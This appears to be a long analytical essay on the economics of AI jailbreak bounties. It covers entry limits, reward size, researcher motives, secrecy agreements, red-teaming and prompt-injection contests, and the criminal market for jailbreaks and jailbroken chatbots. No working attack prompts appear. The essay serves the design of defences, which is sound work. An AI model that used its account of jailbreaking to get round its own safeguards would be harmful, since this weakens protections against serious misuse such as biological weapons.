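OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict entry to their biology bounties. Gersbach and colleagues model such restrictions in an extension where people differ in their chance of finding the flaw and everyone knows those chances. More skilled people are willing to bear higher costs, so they enter more often. Admitting only the most skilled can either raise or lower the chance of success, and so can admitting only the least skilled, depending on how much the excluded people were discouraging the others from entering. When costs are bunched together, cutting the field from four people to two raises the chance of success from 29% to 31%. When costs are spread evenly between $12,500 and $62,500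 and the prize is $50,000, cutting the field from ten to two lowers it from 48% to 21%.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for restricting entry. In its model, contestants choose how hard to work, and prizes go to those who work hardest. The organiser can rank everyone who registers by ability and admit only the top of the list. To maximise the highest individual effort, the organiser should admit two people and offer one prize, because each extra rival lowers the others' expected winnings and so they work less. To maximise total effort, when many people register and costs rise in proportion to effort, the organiser should admit at most about 32% of them and give equal prizes to everyone admitted except the person who works least.

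This result is not a good reason to limit a jailbreak bounty to two people. In the contest that Liu and colleagues study, effort alone determines the result. But a person who searches hard for a jailbreak may still find nothing, so adding more people raises the chance that someone finds one. In their contest, the organiser also knows everyone's ability, which an AI company does not.

Companies can also reduce the number of participants by making it more burdensome to join, for example with long applications or strict rules about evidence. In a model by Oyama and colleagues, researchers choose how hard to search and join only if the expected gain justifies the burden of joining. In their main numerical example, raising that burden by about a third cuts the number of expert researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher searches about 17% harder, but the total amount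 of searching falls by 60%. Each remaining researcher also wins more often, so a platform that looks only at success per researcher could mistake the change for an improvement.

### How well the assumptions fit jailbreaks

The basic model assumes exactly one flaw, which is certain to exist. An AI system's safeguards may have several weaknesses or, in principle, none that anyone can find with reasonable effort. In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic describes tests in which people found four universal jailbreaks for one version of its safeguards and a single universal jailbreak for the next version.

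Gersbach and colleagues account for this by multiplying the prize by the expected number of flaws. With the invented costs above, $25,000 for each of two flaws attracts as many searchers as $50,000 for one. Ten invited people then have a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw, if finding one has no bearing on finding the other. If there is only a 50% chance that a single flaw exists, a $50,000 prize is worth no more than a $25,000 prize for a flaw that is certain to exist, and nobody searches. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests planting a flaw to improve the odds of a reward.

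The model also assumes that people succeed or fail independently of one another, which is harder to justify. People who attack AI models read the same papers and try many of the same techniques, so a defence that stops one of them will often stop the others.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the time everyone who searches finds the jailbreak, and half the time nobody can. Each person's chance is still 1/2. With the same invented costs and a $50,000 prize, ten invited people now succeed 30% of the time instead of 48%, and an unlimited crowd succeeds 40% of the time instead of 80%. Extra searchers add less when they all fail together, and they have to compete for the same prize when they all succeed. Real crowds probably lie somewhere between the two cases, so a company has a reason to invite people with different backgrounds, even if some have weaker records.

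The model also treats a search as a single decision with a fixed cost. Gersbach and colleagues defend this on the grounds that searches often have large starting costs and that people who start often put in full effort. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, however, Anthropic invited 405 people and estimated that they spent about 4,720 hours in total, or under 12 hours per person invited. The four universal jailbreaks in the later tests took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates. The two sets of figures come from different systems, and some of the people invited may never have started. Still, the figures suggest that many participants stopped well before they were likely to succeed. A larger reward could therefore keep people searching for longer as well as bring in new ones. The 2024 bounty also tied payment to how many of the questions a participant got answered, so a participant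 could partly succeed.

### When nobody knows how hard the search is

The model assumes that researchers know their chance of success before they start. In Anthropic's tests, universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find against one version of the safeguards, and the only one found against the improved version took 100 hours. If a researcher's time is worth a hypothetical $100 an hour, the cost of a search rises from $2,700 to $10,000, and the chance of success needed to break even on a $35,000 reward rises from 8% to 29%. Someone who has just received access to a new system cannot tell whether they face the shorter search or the longer one. The figures also cover only researchers who succeeded, so they leave out the time others spent on failed attempts.

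*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests in which nobody knows at first whether success is possible, and people become more pessimistic as they fail. It finds that with this uncertainty, a single prize for the first success is no longer always best.

This version of their two-person example uses invented figures. There is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists. If it does, a researcher who spends a week looking has a 50% chance of finding it. A week's work costs $4,500, the prize is $50,000, and the contest lasts two weeks. Both researchers are willing to work the first week.

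Suppose the company gives the whole prize to the first finder and announces any success at once, splitting the money if both succeed in the same week. If the first week ends without an announcement, each researcher knows that both failed. They now put the chance that a jailbreak exists at only 20%. Another week's work is then worth $3,750 on average, so both give up.

Now suppose the company announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then. A researcher who failed in the first week doesn't know whether the other succeeded. There is a one in six chance that they did, in which case the jailbreak exists and half the prize is still available. On average, a second week is worth about $5,200, so both carry on. The chance that someone finds a jailbreak rises from 37.5% to 46.9%, and the company never pays more than $50,000. Halac and colleagues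 also show that under rules like these, inviting more people can help even when all of them are equally skilled.

Keeping successes secret and sharing the reward have to go together. If the company keeps successes secret but pays only the first finder, a second week of searching is worth just $3,125 to a researcher, because the other researcher may already have won. Under first-finder terms like those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, a company that does not announce a win immediately gives everyone still searching a reason to stop.

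## Do larger rewards work, and what else moves researchers?

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top reward for software flaws. Researchers had been finding about one flaw in the company's most sensitive products every three months, and after the change they found more than three a month. No published study appears to measure how the size of a reward affects jailbreak reports. The evidence on jailbreakers comes from interviews, surveys and prize contests, and it suggests that motives other than money play a large part.

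### What Google got for a larger reward

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by a team at Google Research, uses Google's records for 2023 and 2024. Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. It then raised the maximum for Tier 0, the products in which a flaw would have global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the lowest tier unchanged. The records cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers, after Google's engineers had removed duplicates and invalid reports. For comparison, the study includes two other Google programmes, for product abuse and open-source software, whose posted rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. Those two programmes received 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

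The study measures the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. An elasticity above 1 means the number of bugs rises by a larger percentage than the reward. The study defines the reward as the average amount Google paid per bug, not the posted maximum. For Tier 0, that average rose 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626, while the number of bugs rose 900%, so the elasticity is 7.24.

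| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, main programme | about 37 | about 50 | about 171% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| All, comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

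The contrast between the first two rows fits the idea of an entry threshold, a reward below which searching isn't worthwhile. Searching responds most strongly to a larger reward just above that threshold. In the earlier invented example with ten people invited, raising the prize from $35,000 to $50,000 lifts the chance of a find from 25% to 48%, an elasticity of about 2.1. Raising it from $50,000 to $100,000 lifts the chance to 79%, an elasticity of about 0.6. Before July 2024, looking for Tier 0 bugs may have been barely worthwhile for the people able to find them, while researchers were already finding most of the easy bugs.

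This also means that an elasticity measured at one reward is a poor guide to the elasticity at another. We can't use Google's elasticity of 7.24 to estimate what OpenAI gained by doubling its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The gain may have been small if $25,000 was already well above the threshold, and there was none if $50,000 is still below it.

### Who found the extra bugs

Researchers who had reported to Google before the change found fewer bugs in total after it, though the drop was no larger than the programme's usual turnover would produce. But they found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more reports of exceptional quality. The larger reward seems to have shifted their attention to harder targets.

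Newcomers account for much of the rise in the total. The number of first-time reporters each month hardly changed, and most of them never found a valid bug. But a small group who arrived after July 2024 were unusually productive in their first six months. A company that judged its new reward by sign-ups would have missed almost all of the effect.

The study explains this by distinguishing two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while doing something else, and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professional researchers treat the work as a source of income and choose programmes that pay well. The data can't show whether the newcomers succeeded because they were more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder, or moved over from other companies' programmes. In the last case, other companies lost some of the work that Google gained. The same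 could happen if OpenAI and Anthropic bid against each other for the few people who can find universal jailbreaks.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The Tier 0 figures come from very few bugs, about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since at a constant rate researchers would have found only six or seven of the 26 in the last six months. The size of the response is much less certain. If researchers had found three more Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 4.6.

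The reward side of the calculation is also unreliable. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose 76% although the posted rewards had not changed, so average payments also depend on other things, such as the mix of bugs reported. In the main programme, the average payment rose more for all bugs together than for Tier 0 alone. A shift towards higher-paying bugs probably explains part of that, which means the overall elasticity of 0.21 was calculated by dividing by an increase that researchers' response to the new rewards helped to cause. If we use the posted maximum, which rose 222%, instead of the average payment, the elasticity for Tier 0 falls to about 4, which is still far above 1.

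Difficult bugs can take months to find, so some of the larger reward's effect may have come after the data end in December 2024. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with its own publicity. When the team excludes cloud bugs, the overall rise disappears but the Tier 0 rise remains. A grant to a small group of top researchers that December may have lowered the count, because the study leaves out bugs found under grants and the grant may have drawn those researchers away from ordinary searching. The safest reading is that the larger reward brought in more of the most valuable bugs, but its effect on the total is doubtful.

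### Attention moves to whatever is new

Researchers can also leave a programme whose reward has not changed. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public HackerOne programmes up to early 2016. The rate of discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since the launch. After ten months, it was about 40% of the rate after one month.

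Maillart and colleagues treat a researcher's expected payoff as the chance of reaching a *k*th bug multiplied by the total earned from *k* bugs. Within one programme, the chance falls as *k*^(−1.85) and the total grows as *k*^1.40, so the expected payoff falls as *k*^(−0.45). At the tenth bug it is about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the same measure rises slightly with each bug, so researchers had good reason to leave one programme for another.

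In their simplest analysis, each new programme launched in a month is associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to every existing one. Old programmes lost fewer reports than young ones, although the team had expected them to lose the most. Higher bounties at new programmes may also have drawn more people away, but this effect reached even weak statistical significance in only one of the three versions of the analysis that tested it.

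For a jailbreak bounty, the closest equivalent to a launch is probably the release of a new model. A standing programme that covers each new model gets a fresh target with each release, but it may lose people between releases even if the reward stays the same. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing attention to major changes and raising rewards temporarily. They also suggest putting more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have already done well. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many bugs. This could be partly because programmes with many easy bugs attract more people. Still, the advice to focus on recruiting is in tension with the practice of vetting jailbreakers by their track record.

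### What software bug hunters say they want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked hunters why they start searching, which outcome data can't show. In 2019, they had 56 hunters list everything that affected their work. A second group of 159 then rated the importance of the resulting 54 factors, and the team interviewed 24 people from the two groups.

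The team converted the ratings into scores. The probability that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored highest among the benefits of bug hunting, at 0.191, followed by learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) and protection from legal action (0.118). Altruism scored 0.062 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would rate money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53%.

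Eight of the 24 interviewees said something mattered more to them than money. One preferred programmes that pay nothing, because bugs are easier to find there. When hunters choose between programmes, the most important factor is scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw count. Most interviewees took a wide scope as a sign that they would find something. Bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology have a very narrow scope, so they may need larger prizes to compensate.

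The low score for reputation surprised Akgul and colleagues, and it may not carry over to jailbreakers. They recruited most of their second group by writing to people who had recently published a bug report on one of the two largest bounty platforms. Anyone who disliked the terms of bounty programmes enough to stay away was unlikely to be in the sample. More than half of the group spent under ten hours a week on bounties, so most were not making a living from them, but all had accepted the exchange of reports for money.

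### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were prominent in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional teams, but most attacked models in their own time, mainly out of interest or for pleasure.

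Curiosity was a common starting point. One interviewee described wondering whether a model would do something and then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Most also did it for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" In the entry model, these people have a very low or even negative cost of searching, at least while the search stays interesting. Fun may not keep someone searching for the 27 hours that a universal jailbreak took, on average, in Anthropic's tests.

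Many interviewees also worried about harm, which can motivate either private reporting or public disclosure. Some wanted developers to learn about the risks so that they would not build them into later products, and a private report achieves that. One wanted the public to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control, which a private report cannot achieve, however large the reward. Another wanted to warn other developers that some applications were unsafe to build.

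Status mattered too. Many mentioned the credit for adding something useful to the discussion, or just the attention. One had posted a joke version of a song, which about 100,000 people saw. Others hoped for work, and one said plainly that they wanted to be hired to do this. For one former improviser, publishing a result and seeing how people responded was part of the game.

The interviews can't show which of these motives matter most, and Inie and colleagues deliberately avoid counting them. They also recruited people who were already publishing their results, so we would expect publication to matter to them. Akgul's sample overstates the appeal of bounties because of a similar selection effect. The Inie interviews also took place before OpenAI opened its bug bounty, so participants weren't choosing between posting on Twitter and earning tens of thousands of dollars.

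Jailbreaking interests many people besides enthusiasts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, which works out at roughly one UK adult in eleven. Fun, testing limits and wanting the information were about equally common reasons. The questionnaire was designed around those three, so it offers little evidence about money or status. Most of these attempts would fall far short of earning a bounty, but the figures suggest that plenty of people are willing to try and that companies lack skilled and persistent ones.

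The people Anthropic invited to its 2024 bounty described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and most had tried jailbreaking before.

### Turnout at prize contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people compete to make AI systems break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts.

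In both cases the prize money comes to about $86 per participant. If anyone can enter, people should keep joining until average winnings fall to what the effort is worth to them, so the theory would predict a match like this. But two contests can't confirm it, and these two also differed in length, tasks and the models under attack, any of which could have changed the turnout as much as the prize did.

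Participants in the larger contest made about 900 attempts each. If each attempt took one minute, which is an invented figure, average winnings came to less than $6 an hour for 15 hours of work. That would not attract many professionals. People may have come for enjoyment, the leaderboard or practice, or because they expected to do much better than average. Some would have been right to expect that, since Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results.

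These contests are only a partial guide to jailbreak bounties. The smaller one consisted entirely of prompt injections, and the larger one mixed them with direct attempts by the user. The larger contest also spread its money over several leaderboards, with prizes for speed, for total successes and for being first, so people of middling ability could win something and be publicly ranked. A bounty that pays only for a universal jailbreak offers them no smaller prizes or public ranking.

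Gray Swan has since made the contests a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site with a $300,000 challenge, its largest so far, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The larger prize is evidence that sponsors are willing to pay more, but without turnout figures, it isn't yet clear whether the money attracts more participants.

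Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, was less optimistic about participation in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The community's online chat group still has about 15,000 members, but he says the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people engaged. As models get harder to break, a reward that once attracted enough people may no longer do so.

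That work includes offering rewards other than money. According to Kahn, the new site has challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to join paid testing work. Gray Swan promises participants in *Proving Ground*, its series of weekly challenges, a public profile and a verified record that can help them get hired.

### What a secrecy agreement takes away

OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their biology bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who wants only money gives up little by signing, but someone who wants recognition cannot post the result or use it to support a job application, and colleagues cannot build on it. The agreement also prevents participants from warning the public.

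Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 25% chance of finding something lesser that other researchers would want to read about. Publishing the first would be worth $20,000 to them in reputation and future work, and publishing the second $4,000. A programme that pays $30,000 for a universal jailbreak and allows publication after a fix is worth an average of $3,500 to the researcher (5% of $50,000 plus 25% of $4,000). A programme that bans publication and pays only for a universal jailbreak would have to offer $70,000 to match it. Half of the extra $40,000 replaces the credit for a universal jailbreak. The other half replaces the credit for lesser results, which is worth only $1,000 on average but takes $20,000 to replace because the researcher has just a 5% chance of winning the prize.

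An equally skilled researcher with no interest in publishing would need no extra money to join a secret programme. If the programme pays only an ordinary reward, it will therefore tend to fill up with people who care mostly about cash, and may lose academics and well-known jailbreakers who are just as skilled.

The evidence suggests that limits on publication deter few software bug hunters. Akgul and colleagues' participants ranked restrictive publication rules 14th out of 16 challenges, and whether a programme allows publication 12th out of 15 factors in choosing one. But they rated access to other people's published reports the third most useful of 13 platform features, and 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from such reports. Hunters don't much mind if one programme is secret, as long as most are not. Each company can therefore lose little by keeping its own reports private,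 while benefiting from hunters who learned from other companies' reports. Both companies that pay for jailbreaks require secrecy, so a newcomer has few paid discoveries to learn from.

A company has good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but it can still credit the people who find one. It could name successful participants, confirm to an employer that someone had passed the test, or let them publish a summary without the prompts. Gray Swan runs public contests, where people build a reputation, and private ones, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Researchers lose less by keeping their work secret if they have already made their name somewhere else.

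### Can payment put people off?

Economists and psychologists call it crowding out when payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something. Someone who jailbreaks models to protect the public might feel less public-spirited when a company pays for it. A hobbyist who never thought about what an evening of their time was worth may start to once they are paid for it.

Suppose that joining a paid programme makes a researcher's work less enjoyable or meaningful, and that this loss is worth *d* dollars to them. Payment then makes them more willing to search only if the expected reward, *pV*, is greater than *d*, where *p* is their chance of winning and *V* is the prize. With an invented *d* of $800, a $50,000 prize attracts a researcher with a 5% chance of winning, whose expected reward is $2,500, but puts off one with a 1% chance, whose expected reward is $500. For very hard jailbreaks,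 even a prize that looks generous may therefore be too small to make up for the lost enjoyment or sense of purpose.

It is unknown whether paying jailbreakers crowds out their other motives in this way. In Google's data, the total number of bugs did not fall when rewards rose, which is slight evidence against crowding out. But Google had already been paying for years, and the effect may occur when payment is introduced rather than when it increases. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that bounty hunting was enjoyable as a hobby but would lose its appeal as a full-time job. Four others said they would report a bug even without pay, and being paid for earlier ones had evidently not changed that.

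Job offers might have a similar effect. Maillart and colleagues discuss Uber, which designed its 2016 bounty partly to find security experts to hire. They argue that this could discourage researchers who do not expect an offer, though they did not test it. Contests that lead to paid work could also discourage hobbyists who come to think of them as job interviews.

Crowding out is less of a danger when people can refuse the money, because anyone who finds a bounty distasteful can still report a jailbreak without pay, at some risk to their account. The terms attached to the money are probably a larger risk. A researcher who would happily take $50,000 may still refuse to stay silent for it, in which case the company needs to change the agreement rather than the amount.

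OpenAI's July 2026 increase does little to separate these effects, because the company changed the programme's length and scope at the same time. A better test would offer different rewards to randomly chosen groups of accepted applicants. A company could also let each applicant choose between the full reward with complete secrecy and a smaller one with the right to publish an account that leaves out the working prompts. It could then vary the smaller reward to learn how much money researchers would give up to publish.

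## Will a finder report a jailbreak rather than use, sell or publish it?

A finder who cares only about money will report a jailbreak if the reward is at least what they could gain by exploiting or selling it. The limited evidence on prices suggests that the $35,000 and $50,000 rewards for biology jailbreaks are more than most people could earn by selling one. But only vetted researchers can claim those rewards, and money does little to influence someone who would give a jailbreak away or who wants to use it themselves.

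### How a reward sorts finders

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a race between a company's staff and outside hackers to find a single flaw in the company's system. The company announces a single reward for everyone, and then all the competitors decide how hard to search. Each competitor's chance of being first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for how hard the flaw is to find. A hacker who wins the race either takes the reward or misuses the flaw, whichever is worth more to them.

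The reward divides the hackers into three groups. Cooperative hackers would gain so little from misuse that they wouldn't search without a reward. Coopetitive hackers would attack if there were no programme, but the reward is high enough to make them report instead. Competitive hackers can gain more from misuse than the company is offering, so they attack either way.

The company gains from attack diversion when coopetitive hackers who would have caused a loss collect a payment instead. It gains from protection delegation when more people search on its side, which makes an attacker less likely to find a flaw first. Delegation is worth most to a company whose own staff are poor at finding flaws, but diversion can make a programme worthwhile even when outsiders search less efficiently than the staff. The paper suggests that this is why Google and Meta, whose products attract many casual hackers,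 run bounties, while Oracle, which sells specialised business software, has criticised them.

A company with a bounty also searches less itself, because an outsider's discovery now does it less harm on average. Attackers may respond by searching harder. The paper proves that the system still becomes more secure overall.

Private jailbreak programmes probably provide a lot of delegation and very little diversion. Vetting keeps out people who might misuse what they find, and those are the people a reward could divert. Someone with no track record who is tempted to sell a biology jailbreak has little chance of being allowed to claim OpenAI's $50,000 reward. They could go to 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from anyone, but its top reward is $15,000. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* argues that companies with powerful AI security tools will still benefit from bounties, particularly when the main benefit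 is diversion. If that is right, a developer that automates its own search for jailbreaks will rely less on a small group of trusted outsiders but will have just as much reason to win over untrusted ones.

### The price of winning over one more group

In an invented example, 60% of jailbreaks are first found by people who would gain almost nothing from misusing them, 30% by people who could make $30,000, and 10% by people who could make $500,000. The example also assumes that the reward does not affect how hard anyone searches.

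| Reward | Share of finds reported | Average payment per find | Share of finds misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 60% | $15,000 | 40% |
| $30,000 | 90% | $27,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 90% | $45,000 | 10% |
| $500,000 | 100% | $500,000 | 0% |

Raising the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 costs the company an average of $30,000 more per find and prevents misuse 30% of the time, so it saves money only if misuse costs the company more than $100,000. Half of the extra $30,000 goes to people who would have reported for $25,000 anyway. If the company could keep paying them $25,000 and offer $50,000 only to people who value misuse at $30,000, the increase would save money whenever misuse cost more than $50,000.

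A company that knew everyone's misuse value would offer $30,000, which pays off if misuse costs the company more than $40,000. A higher reward achieves nothing more until it reaches $500,000, and going that high makes sense only if misuse costs the company more than about $4.7 million, because everyone who reports gets the higher amount. In practice companies can only guess at misuse values, so some will pay more than they need to and others will offer slightly too little.

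Finders who would gain little from misuse hold the reward down, because the company has to pay them any increase too. If they made 80% of first finds, people who could make $30,000 from misuse made 15%, and people who could make $500,000 made 5%, then raising the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 would save the company money only if each misuse cost it more than about $183,000. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* offers this effect as an explanation for hackers' complaints about low pay. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when the top reward in its public programme was $10,000. The paper also finds that when misuse is lucrative for coopetitive hackers, the company's best reward can fall as more cooperative hackers join.

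One remedy is to pay finders different amounts. Apple pays at most half of its maximum reward for a report with a basic proof of concept instead of a working exploit. The paper argues that this discourages people who would gain little from misuse from putting in too much effort.

In the full model, a larger reward also makes people search harder. The company then pays more, but attackers find jailbreaks first less often, so the true break-even point could be above or below $100,000. A company that cares more about security than cost can ignore the payments to people who would have reported anyway, and should attract as many of those people as it can. An extra $15,000 in such payments is small compared with the harm from a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon.

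### Harm that falls on other people

The example so far assumes that the company bears the whole cost of misuse, but much of the harm from jailbreaks falls on people who have no connection with the company. Suppose misuse would do $1 million of harm, of which the company would bear 3%, or $30,000. Raising the reward from $25,000 to $30,000 would cost the company an average of $12,000 per find and save it $9,000, so it would not raise the reward. The increase would have spared everyone else an average of $291,000 in harm per find.

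*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that companies tend to offer too little even when they bear the full loss. A reward is a cost to the company, but for society the money only changes hands. Suppose misuse would do $35,000 of harm, all of it borne by the company. The same increase in the reward would prevent $10,500 of harm on average, but the company would still refuse because it would have to pay out $12,000. An AI company setting a jailbreak bounty has both reasons to underpay.

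A government could fine companies when misuse occurs or subsidise their rewards. Either policy raises the reward, but a fine also makes the company search harder for flaws itself, while a subsidy makes it rely more on outsiders. The paper therefore favours fines for companies that search efficiently and subsidies for those that don't. It also notes that the European Union has sponsored bounties for some open-source software since 2017.

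A jailbreak that does little harm can also have serious consequences for the company. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline over one such jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard of it from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release new ones.

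The threat of losing a model gives a company a strong reason to find jailbreaks before anyone else does. But a larger reward would probably not have changed what happened here, because Amazon had already reported the jailbreak and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The bounty models leave out the option of telling a government. A finder can easily do that as well as report to the company, whereas a sale is harder to combine with reporting.

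### A race between researchers and attackers

In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) fix in advance who is an ethical hacker and who is an attacker, so the outcome of their model depends on which side finds a severe flaw first. An ethical hacker who finds it first receives a bounty, *V*, and a gain in reputation worth *R*. An attacker who finds it first gains *A*, and anyone who finds it later gets nothing.

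An ethical hacker's search effort is proportional to the bounty plus the dollar value of the recognition, so a dollar's worth of recognition produces as much searching as a dollar of cash. If a secrecy agreement takes away the recognition, the company has to raise the bounty by the same amount to keep hackers searching as hard.

Gal-Or and colleagues' formulas show that the company will not choose to do this. Suppose, with invented figures, that two ethical hackers and two attackers are looking for a flaw that is certain to exist, and that searching at full intensity would cost any of them $25,000. The probability that an ethical hacker is first is then

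½ + (*V* + *R* − *A*) / $600,000.

If attackers and ethical hackers have equal amounts to gain, each side has an even chance of being first. Suppose instead that an attacker would gain $100,000, the company would lose $400,000 from an attack, and recognition is worth $40,000 to an ethical hacker. The company then does best with a bounty of $80,000, and an ethical hacker is first 53% of the time.

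If the company then imposes secrecy and the recognition disappears, it would need a bounty of $120,000 to keep its chances at 53%. But its best bounty is only $100,000, and the ethical hackers' chance falls to 50%. In general, when both sides have the same search costs, the best bounty is

½(*L* + *A* − *R*) − *k*,

where *L* is the company's loss from an attack, and *k* depends on the number of people searching, their costs and the chance that a flaw exists. In this example *k* is $150,000. The company replaces only half of any recognition it takes away, because a larger bounty also has to be paid in all the cases where an ethical hacker would have been first anyway. Secrecy therefore reduces the amount of searching even when the company sets the bounty as well as it can. By the same formula, the bounty should rise by 50 cents for every extra dollar that attackers stand to gain.

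Gal-Or and colleagues also calculate how many ethical hackers a private programme should invite. The best number is always smaller than the number of attackers, because extra hackers discourage the others from searching. Their formula gives about five invitations for ten attackers and fifty for a hundred. It is a doubtful guide for jailbreaks, because an AI company cannot count the attackers and the model assumes that somebody will find any flaw that exists. A universal jailbreak may go unfound, in which case an extra searcher is worth more than the model implies.

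In the model, an ethical hacker might publish a severe flaw without warning, harming the company, but if there is a bounty programme, all ethical hackers join it and follow its rules. This seems reasonable for people who have signed up, since they could lose the reward and their reputation by breaking the rules. But the jailbreakers who most want to publish are the least likely to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the programme has the least effect on the people who pose most of the publication risk.

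### What jailbreaks sell for

The little evidence on jailbreak prices mostly suggests that they are low. The security company ZeroFox's *Flash Report* of June 2026 repeats a criminal forum user's claim that sellers on Telegram offer jailbreak prompts cheaply. ZeroFox itself found offers for recent Claude models, without prices, and none for Fable 5. Another forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release and gave away the complete file with an explanation, though it is unclear whether the method worked.

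*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the best study of these forums, draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts and follows the discussion up to July 2026. Since late 2024, forum users have found it increasingly hard to get jailbreaks for the main commercial models, and those they find usually stop working within a week. Many now share well-known jailbreaks for open models, which people can run on their own computers, where developers cannot update them. A jailbreak that may fail within days isn't worth much to a buyer. Buyers also have reason to distrust sellers, since fake offers of access to Claude became noticeably more common in 2026.

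A seller can rent out access to a jailbroken model instead of selling the jailbreak itself. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes criminal chatbots built on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, an open model, with altered instructions. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* gives typical prices of €60 to €100 a month, or up to €5,000 for a private version. At €80 a month, a seller with 100 subscribers would earn less than €1,900 in the week a typical jailbreak lasts. Matching OpenAI's $50,000 reward in that week would take more than 2,000 subscribers. The comparison is rough because the prices come from a single news report and some of these products don't depend on a jailbreak.

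Free alternatives also keep prices down. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that together named 61 uncensored models, which have no safeguards to defeat. A jailbreak of a commercial model is worth only as much as that model adds to what a criminal can already get for free. In 2024, the apparent developers of one criminal chatbot withdrew it and told forum users that a well-known jailbreak of ChatGPT would work at least as well.

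But the gap between commercial models and the free alternatives can widen. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum user finding a new vulnerability with a language model, so someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have something more valuable than anything these forums have traded so far. The study also leaves out organised crime and governments, which can pay more than a forum user and don't need to advertise. Although low forum prices are good evidence that a modest reward can compete with a casual sale, we can't infer much from them about the few buyers who matter most.

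Some finders, such as a person who wants to build a biological weapon, intend to use the jailbreak rather than sell it, and no plausible reward would persuade them to report it. A bounty can still help in that case if a researcher finds the same jailbreak first and the company manages to block it.

### Jailbreaks that people give away

Many jailbreakers ask for no money. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked, and the site listed the most popular first. *Dark LLMs* (2025) counted about 141,000 users in a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT.

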